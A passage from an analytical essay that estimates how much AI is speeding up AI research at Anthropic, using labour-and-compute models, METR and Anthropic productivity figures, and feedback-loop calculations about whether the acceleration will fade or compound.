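software progress = (labour)^0.5 × (research compute)^0.5.

Labour here means the useful work that people and AI do together, and each quantity is a multiple of its old value. If research compute is unchanged, tripling software progress requires 3², or nine, times as much labour, so researchers must get nine times as much done with AI as they would without it.

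Cotra allows for software progress two to three times as fast as before, which implies a four- to ninefold gain in labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the pace. Cotra therefore guesses that the current gain is about tenfold. This is like giving each researcher ten days of work time for every calendar day. Making the team ten times as large would achieve less, because large teams waste effort on coordination.

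This result is very sensitive to small changes in the measured pace because the calculation squares the software figure. Across METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the required gain in labour ranges from 4 to 21 times. If AI accounts for only 80% of a 1.9-fold pace, the required gain is about 6 times. If the estimate that includes all developers is right, the required gain is only about 3 times, even if AI accounts for all of the pace.

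### Direct evidence on researchers' productivity

Measurements of researchers' output give lower figures than Cotra's, though most of them are older. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, worked out what this might mean for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI didn't help with anything else, their total output rises by

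8^0.5 = 2.8 times.

The answer depends little on how well code can substitute for other research work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute, AI must have made coding extremely fast to produce an eightfold increase in code, and researchers will have gained a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will have spent more of their time on it, so the same increase implies a smaller gain per hour.

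The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded by a factor of 1.8, the gain in research output falls to about 2. Researchers may also write programs that they wouldn't have bothered with before and that do little for their research. Kwa's central estimate of the gain is about 2.5.

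Researchers themselves report much larger gains. Anthropic's staff estimated a gain of about 4 times in March 2026, and Cotra cites informal reports of about 12 times from internal models. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines such gains strictly. A fourfold gain means that AI helps as much as if every employee, working without AI, did four hours of work in each hour, at every activity including meetings. According to the post, Anthropic's models were very unlikely to be that useful yet.

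Self-reports can be unreliable. In METR's trial with data from early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that many developers refused to take part in a later trial because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable but three times as fast.

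Something other than more useful internal models probably caused part of the speed-up of 9 or 10 times in October. That figure and the spring figure of 2.5 times could both be right if the newest models were much more useful, but that would be a very steep rise in a few months.

### More computing power for experiments

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, they will have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out this role for research compute, because final training runs use only a small part of developers' research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that these runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

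Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's with slightly different exponents:

software progress = (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If research compute stays the same, a threefold speed-up requires 3^(1/0.55), or about 7.4, times as much labour. If research compute doubles, it contributes a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. The remaining factor of 3 / 1.37, or about 2.2, requires about 4.2 times as much labour. The table shows how much the answer changes with such assumptions.

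| Software progress | Exponent for labour | Research compute | Labour required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 0.55 | Unchanged | 3.5 times |
| Three times as fast | 0.5 | Unchanged | 9 times |
| Three times as fast | 0.55 | Unchanged | 7.4 times |
| Three times as fast | 0.55 | Doubled | 4.2 times |
| Three times as fast | 0.55 | Tripled | 3 times |

In the last row, labour and research compute grow by the same multiple, which is what a company would choose if it could buy any amount of computing power at a fixed price. Labour then accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that share by METR's 80% puts AI's direct help at 44% of the acceleration, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

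"Unchanged" in the table means growing at the old rate. Anthropic's research compute was already rising before October 2025, so only growth beyond that rate can explain an acceleration. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) shows that the company's total spending has grown very fast since 2023. But that total includes the cost of serving customers, and a long-run average can't show whether research spending grew faster in the past year. Additional chips are also hard to get at short notice, and taking them from customers reduces revenue. If computing power was scarce, Anthropic would have bought less of it than the model assumes, and AI would account for more of the acceleration.

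Both ways of dividing the credit are defensible. If Anthropic added computing power only because AI had given its researchers more to test, the whole gain would disappear without AI. But Tadepalli's division is more useful for predictions, because an AI's improvements to software cost almost nothing to copy, whereas someone has to build and power the chips for every additional experiment. Tadepalli also concludes that limits on research compute would slow AI progress more than METR's figure would lead one to expect.

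### Growth that fades and growth that compounds

A faster pace this year doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing. Let A be the efficiency of AI methods. The simplest version of their model is

dA/dt = k × A^m.

The constant k reflects the fixed supply of people and chips. The exponent m combines two effects:

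- Past discoveries change how hard it is to make new ones. If the easy ideas go first, this effect is weak or even negative.
- Better methods produce more capable AI, which does more research. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop.

The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(m − 1), so it rises as A grows if m is above 1 and falls if m is below 1. By the time efficiency has risen tenfold, the growth rate is 63% of its starting value if m is 0.8 and 158% if m is 1.2. If m is exactly 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. Without help from AI, m is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which have needed more and more researchers to keep up steady growth.

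Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of the loop's strength. They assume that research effort and efficiency have both tripled each year, so growth in effort produces equal growth in efficiency. Multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate from engineers' reports that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. If the index rises by 14 points in a year, a 9% gain per point compounds to roughly a 3.3-fold gain in research productivity, and a 15% gain per point to a sevenfold gain.

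On these numbers the strength of the loop is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. In Yudkowsky's terms, each improvement would lead to another one 0.59 times as large, so growth from feedback alone would fade. The total would approach 1 / (1 − 0.59), or about 2.4 times the original improvement, so the loop could still more than double the progress that people and chips would make without it. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is compatible with either growth that fades or growth that compounds.

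Under the same assumptions, if efficiency is now growing 27-fold a year, research effort must also grow 27-fold a year, rather than threefold, to sustain that pace. The pace can't last unless AI's contribution keeps rising very steeply.

The estimate of 0.59 is fragile, however. Cunningham and colleagues also give a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, which counts all of a developer's methods. If research effort still triples each year, this lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so a figure of 9% would be enough for growth to compound. They also believe this figure has been rising recently. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

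In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's nine authors, consider several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power. They do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure about the link from more capable models to faster progress in algorithms.

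### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Much of that uncertainty is about how well human or AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally at first, and AI then multiplies labour by ten while research compute stays the same.

| How labour and experiments combine | Research output |
|---|---|
| Each is useless without more of the other | Unchanged |
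| Each partly makes up for the other, as in Cotra's calculation | 3.2 times |
| Each fully replaces the other | 5.5 times |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether labour can replace research compute at leading AI companies. Its basic model suggests that labour can do so quite easily. A second model, which accounts for the need to run experiments near the scale of the largest training runs, suggests that it can hardly do so at all. The data were too limited to show which model is right. If the second is, a shortage of chips would soon limit the work of millions of automated researchers.

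Gundlach and colleagues' work on past progress makes the second model more plausible, because the most valuable algorithms saved the most compute in large training runs. Small experiments could have missed much of their value. But better researchers waste fewer experiments, and a company can reuse the results of old ones. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, and a bottleneck could still appear after that year.

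AI may also speed up some parts of research but not others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. In March 2026, for example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the training of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by roughly 11%. An agent can do this quickly because each trial takes about five minutes and produces a clear score. Testing a new design for a leading model takes far longer and costs far more.

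If AI improves only some of the steps in building a model, progress can speed up and then stall. Suppose two steps each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so the whole process becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the improved step needed no computing power, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. Further gains would have to come from the other step. Some steps also have a natural limit. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, improving the program can at most double that speed.

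### A loop that needs only some abilities

Feedback could compound without making AI much better at most kinds of work. The core feedback loop depends only on abilities that help with AI research, such as writing fast code and running experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call these abilities narrow, as distinct from the broad ones that raise economic output. Because success in AI research is often easy to measure, AI could improve quickly in this area and in similar ones, such as mathematics, but more slowly at judging a legal dispute or running a project.

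Whether the fourth premise leads to rapid growth in general intelligence therefore depends partly on the third, that improvement is broad. If training methods discovered by AI make models better at everything, discovering them faster will speed up progress in every skill. If some skills need data that only people can supply, such as expert judgements about messy cases, progress in those skills will be limited by how quickly people supply it. METR's assessment can't settle which is the case, because it measured progress on well-specified tasks, where acceleration would show up either way.

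Broad abilities also matter for a financial feedback loop. More useful AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to build better AI. This loop can overcome a shortage of research compute when clever software can't, but its speed depends on how quickly factories and power stations are built and how quickly customers increase their spending. It also gives a company that keeps its best AI secret a reason to sell it, since the company would otherwise need another way to pay for the chips.
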